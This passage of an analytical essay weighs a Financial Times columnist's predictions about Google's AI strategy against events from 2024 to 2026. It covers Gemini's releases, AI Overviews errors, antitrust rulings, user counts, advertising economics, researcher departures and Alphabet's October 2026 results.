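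Thompson thought Google could try to build an assistant so good that people would buy its phones to get it. That would put search revenue at risk and anger the other companies that make Android phones. The safer course was to add AI to existing products and sell it through Google's cloud business, but he feared this course might mean a slow decline. In 2024 Google mostly took the safer course, and it offered the Gemini app on iPhones as well as Android phones.

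### Gemini in 2024

Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024, as promised, for about $20 a month, the same price as ChatGPT's paid version. It renamed Bard Gemini on the same day. Ultra roughly matched GPT-4, which was by then almost a year old. A week later Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a smaller model that it said performed about as well as Ultra while using less computing power.

In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro took first place that August, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with a newer model. Waters was not wrong, since he had written only that Google hoped to match or leapfrog GPT-4, but his column did not account for other competitors.

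Google suffered a larger embarrassment two weeks after Ultra's release, when Gemini's image generator, asked for German soldiers of 1943, produced some who were Black or Asian. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The episode shifted Thompson's emphasis from Google's business model to its culture, which he now argued was the company's biggest challenge in AI, according to the summary of his article on Stratechery.

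In April Pichai moved the Responsible AI team into Google DeepMind, along with the remaining teams that built models. The Decoder's *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models* reports that the Responsible AI team would play a larger part in developing new models, and that Google would standardise its launch requirements and spend more on testing. The move corrected one weakness of the 2023 merger by putting the team's researchers beside the people whose work they were meant to check, but it also made them answer to the executives responsible for releasing Gemini.

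Waters's expectation about regulators was the most accurate in the column. In June 2024 the European Commission asked for information about Google's deal to install Gemini Nano on Samsung phones, to find out how it might affect competition. In August a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Department of Justice asked the court in November to make Google sell Chrome. Google had been slow to use the advantage that Waters saw in the browser. It did not give Chrome users a Gemini assistant that could analyse the open page until 2025.

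## Search defended, advertising in doubt, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short summaries written by Gemini, above the ordinary search results for millions of people in the US. Some of the first summaries were ridiculous. When the Financial Times asked about eating rocks, Google answered that the right ones could be good for you because they contain minerals. In other summaries, Google recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off and named Barack Obama as the only Muslim US president.

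The Financial Times' *Google’s AI search tool tells users to ‘eat rocks’ for your health* attributed the errors to the way language models predict words, which can produce fluent falsehoods, but that explains only part of the problem. The advice about rocks apparently came from a satirical article in The Onion, and the advice about glue may have come from an old joke on Reddit. Google's system probably found the jokes on real web pages and repeated them as fact. Google replied that most Overviews were of high quality and that some of the examples in circulation were doctored. The freely available copy of the article has no byline, so it cannot be used as evidence of Waters's views.

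Google kept the feature and gave users no way to opt out. Two years later, the New York Times found Google's AI answers correct 90 per cent of the time, according to *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, a Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google disputed the analysis and said its answers were more accurate. One wrong answer in ten is a lot if people rely on search for things like the right dose of medicine for a three-month-old, as Pichai told a Stanford audience in April 2024.

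### Waters's case in July 2025

People kept using Google despite the mistakes. In late July 2025, in the week of Alphabet's quarterly results, Waters wrote in his Financial Times column *Google’s AI fight is moving to new ground* that the company had defended itself against the first wave of disruption from generative AI. He thought the real challenge had "barely begun". Google had about a third of the world's digital advertising market, and it had built that business on guiding people around the web. Waters argued that rivals might soon be able to take much of that business.

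Waters wrote that people seemed to like the summaries, which he took as evidence that Google had defended search successfully. Google said users were making 10 per cent more of the types of queries that produced summaries. Pew Research had found that US users who saw a summary were about half as likely to click on a link, yet search advertising revenue was still growing solidly.

On those figures, if 100 searches used to produce 40 clicks, 110 searches at half the rate would produce 22, a fall of 45 per cent. But Google earns nothing from a click on an ordinary link, so most of that loss falls on the websites that would have received the visitors. Summaries also tend to answer factual questions, which never earned Google much. Some of the difference in clicks may also come from the kind of question asked, since searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't. Pew's finding was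 therefore bad news for publishers, but a weaker warning for Google than it first appeared.

### Monthly users and daily users

Waters was more worried about what people did outside search. ChatGPT had broken many people's habit of turning to a search engine whenever they needed something online, and Google's chatbot app was far behind. About 450mn people used Gemini at least once a month, roughly half as many as used ChatGPT. Waters considered daily use the more important comparison. ChatGPT had nearly five times as many daily users, and each used it twice as much on average. Together, these figures put ChatGPT's total daily use at close to ten times Gemini's.

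A monthly count includes people who open an app once as well as those who use it every day. On Waters's figures, a monthly user of ChatGPT was about two and a half times as likely as a monthly user of Gemini to open the app on a given day. This is a rough estimate, because the daily figures were several months older than the monthly ones. A company that wants to handle people's shopping needs them to open its app by habit, and Gemini, with 450mn monthly users, was much further behind ChatGPT in daily use than in monthly use.

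Google produced the daily estimates in the spring of 2025 for the antitrust trial over remedies for its search monopoly. OODA Loop, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that a case about the past had turned into a fight about the future of AI. Pichai testified that he had seen people with seven to nine chatbot apps on their home screens. The estimates may be sound, but Google had a reason to look weak in court, since a judge may go easier on a monopolist that faces a strong new rival.

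The argument about competition seems to have helped. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell Chrome or Android, although he ordered it to share search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution deals. Axios' *AI is Google's competition. Will a DOJ ruling help Google fight back?* (2025) pointed out that the ruling's emphasis on AI was also a good argument against owning Alphabet's shares. In *The Future of Search*, MacKenzie (2025) likewise thought chatbots might be a more serious threat to Google than the antitrust cases.

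MacKenzie also notes that when Mozilla tried changing the default search engine in its Firefox browser, many users switched straight back to Google. Waters argued that this loyalty might not carry over to a separate app. Default placement protects Google in browsers (it paid Apple alone about $20bn for this in 2022), but with AI apps, he wrote, "the field is wide open".

### Charging for actions

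Waters expected AI agents to do the most damage to advertising. He wrote that if people let agents act for them and click less, "search advertising will atrophy", and Google will have to earn money from actions instead of attention. His December 2023 column had left out this threat.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent, which navigates websites for its user, the week before the column appeared. The FT had also reported that OpenAI was preparing to take a cut of sales made through ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced shopping inside the chatbot that September, with merchants including Etsy and Walmart, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CFOtech UK reported a fee of 4 per cent on sales by Shopify merchants from late January 2026.

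Commissions may be a poor substitute for adverts. Suppose an insurer pays Google $3 a click and one click in 20 leads to a sale. Google earns $60 for each policy sold, $57 of it from clicks that didn't lead to a sale. At a commission of 4 per cent, the policy would have to cost $1,500 to bring in the same $60, and a $50 pair of shoes would bring in $2. Merchants might pay a higher rate for a guaranteed sale, and Google could take commissions on purchases that never involved an advert, but it would lose the income from people who click and don't buy.

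Google has tried to make money from both purchases and adverts in its AI products. It introduced a shared technical standard for purchases by AI agents, and CMOtech US reported that American shoppers would be able to buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google search. Few consumers were using any company's chatbot checkout in early 2026. Google also designed adverts to appear in its AI answers. Olson (2026), in *Google’s AI shift is causing a collective freak-out*, explained that these adverts could include their own chat agent, so a customer might deal with an advertiser without visiting its website.

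Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would test adverts below ChatGPT's answers for users on its free and cheapest plans. Waters had written that OpenAI expected to make its money from transactions, and he did not discuss whether it would also sell adverts. OpenAI's move into adverts strengthens his claim that Google's hold on advertising is open to challenge, but the challenge is still small. Emerging Europe's *Ads infinitum* gives OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT advert revenue as $1bn a year at the current rate, an amount Google's search business takes in roughly every day and a half.

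### The case that Google recovered

Waters thought Google could still succeed. Its models ranked as highly as OpenAI's on many tests, and he doubted that any company could keep a technical lead for long. Google also had 15 services with at least 500mn users each, which it could use to promote its AI and collect data to improve it. He named subscriptions and cloud computing as two bright spots, and saw Project Mariner, Google's prototype of an agent that uses a browser, as a sign that the company was becoming inventive again.

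Events supported the more hopeful side of the column for most of the following year. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to immediate praise for its reasoning and coding. A Bloomberg article carried by Fortune (2025) recalled that analysts had been saying for three years that Google was behind, and added, "Not anymore." In January 2026 Apple agreed to base a future version of its voice assistant, Siri, on Gemini. Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* noted that Google's search revenue in the first quarter was 19 per cent higher than a year earlier.

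By May, Google was reporting 900mn regular users of Gemini. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer described this as about equal to OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT and reported a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google could win the AI race. Waters's warning about user counts still applies, because Google usually counts monthly users and OpenAI usually counts weekly users, so equal totals would still leave ChatGPT ahead. Even so, doubling Gemini's audience in a year was an achievement, and it owed a lot to the distribution Waters had described.

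At its developer conference that month, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, before any larger one. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* attributed this to a preference for models that Google could afford to run across products with billions of users. But cheap models have drawbacks. In *the dumbass in the cloud* (2026), the economics writer Dan Davies recounts that when he used Google's AI answers while checking a book, he found libellous claims about three people in them before he was a quarter of the way through.

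### Departures and a reorganisation

In June 2026 two of Google's best-known researchers left within days of each other, one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, and John Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 per cent in a day, a loss of $264bn in value, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* (2026).

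Jeff Dean followed in August, leaving Google after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026) reported that Alphabet was backing it. In the same reorganisation, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman, focusing mainly on longer-term research. Dean and Hassabis, who had led Google's rival labs before the merger, had both stepped back from its main AI work.

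The research firm SemiAnalysis said that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had dropped to zero. It blamed a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture more than the loss of any one person. Hayden Field, a reporter discussing the claim on The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, thought it went much too far, since Gemini 3 had led the field only months before. She expected Google to keep catching up with other labs without staying in front. She also worried about staff. Dean had opposed the use of AI in lethal autonomous weapons, and a Google employee told her that colleagues saw his departure as a blow to the company's morality.

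SemiAnalysis had some evidence for its view at the time. By early September Google had released four Flash models in 106 days but still had not released its flagship, according to a headline on Fortune's *Google AI* page. But Gemini 4 was out by October, and Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the model's Argon version had scored above the earlier trend. Gemini 4 is now among the strongest public models, so odds of zero look far too low. It is too early to judge whether Google can keep up without the people it lost.

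The Verge's host, Nilay Patel, raised another possibility, that Google does not need the best model and could instead put adequate ones into its own products and sell computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The October results

Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026, published on 28 October, were the most direct test so far of Waters's argument about advertising. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that search revenue had risen 12 per cent to $63.35bn. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and the Gemini app had reached 1bn users. Yet Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent the next day, a loss of nearly $500bn in market value according to Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026).

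A JP Morgan analyst had asked on the earnings call why revenue growth was slowing while searches were accelerating. In the exchange Davies quotes, management answered that AI Mode was growing strongly and that Google was seeing "lower monetization" there. Management added that experiments with adverts had gone well and that Google was extending them to more users, queries and countries. Davies attributes the answer to the finance chief, but the analyst had addressed the question to Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, and other reports name Schindler as the speaker.

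How much this matters depends on whether AI Mode searches are new or replace ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary search earns 4.5 cents and an AI Mode search earns 1.5 cents, and that total searches grow from 100 to 115. If all 15 extra searches happen in AI Mode and ordinary searches stay at 100, revenue rises by 5 per cent. If 30 happen in AI Mode and ordinary searches drop to 85, revenue falls by 5 per cent. In its answer, management did not say how many AI Mode searches were new and how many were replacements.

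Advertising has not declined yet. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's filing that paid clicks rose 8 per cent and the price per click rose 4 per cent, which together account for the 12 per cent growth in revenue. Clicks had risen 11 per cent over the first nine months, so their growth was slowing. Waters predicted a decline only if agents came to guide more of what people do online, whereas in October Google described people asking questions in AI Mode. The risk that chatbot-style search will bring in less income is closer to Ramaswamy's 2023 warning about the innovator's dilemma.

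Davies suggests why Google might accept the loss. If a monopolist's profits would otherwise fall from 100 to 50, it may sensibly make a large investment that only keeps them from falling below 90. On this view, AI Mode could be a good decision and still disappoint investors. Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, was less reassured, because Google's plan for earning more from AI search depends on a business model it has never made work.

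Some advertisers were already spending elsewhere. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, cites a New York Times interview with Marshall Evans, a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on search adverts from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to Reddit and streaming services. One client is weak evidence of a wider shift when total spending is rising. Landymore also emphasises that search adverts fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, but that happened mainly because the cloud division was growing faster. Cloud revenue doubled to $30.71bn, adding more than twice as many dollars as search did, and the division's operating profit tripled to $11.12bn.

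Waters's column did not consider the websites that Google's answers draw on. Betteridge (2026) argues in *Ten Blue Links “who’s afraid of the ten blue links?” edition* that these sites are adapting to losing visitors from Google, and that this is starting to hurt Google too. Reddit, long one of the sites that gained the most from search traffic, now plans to push its visitors to log in.
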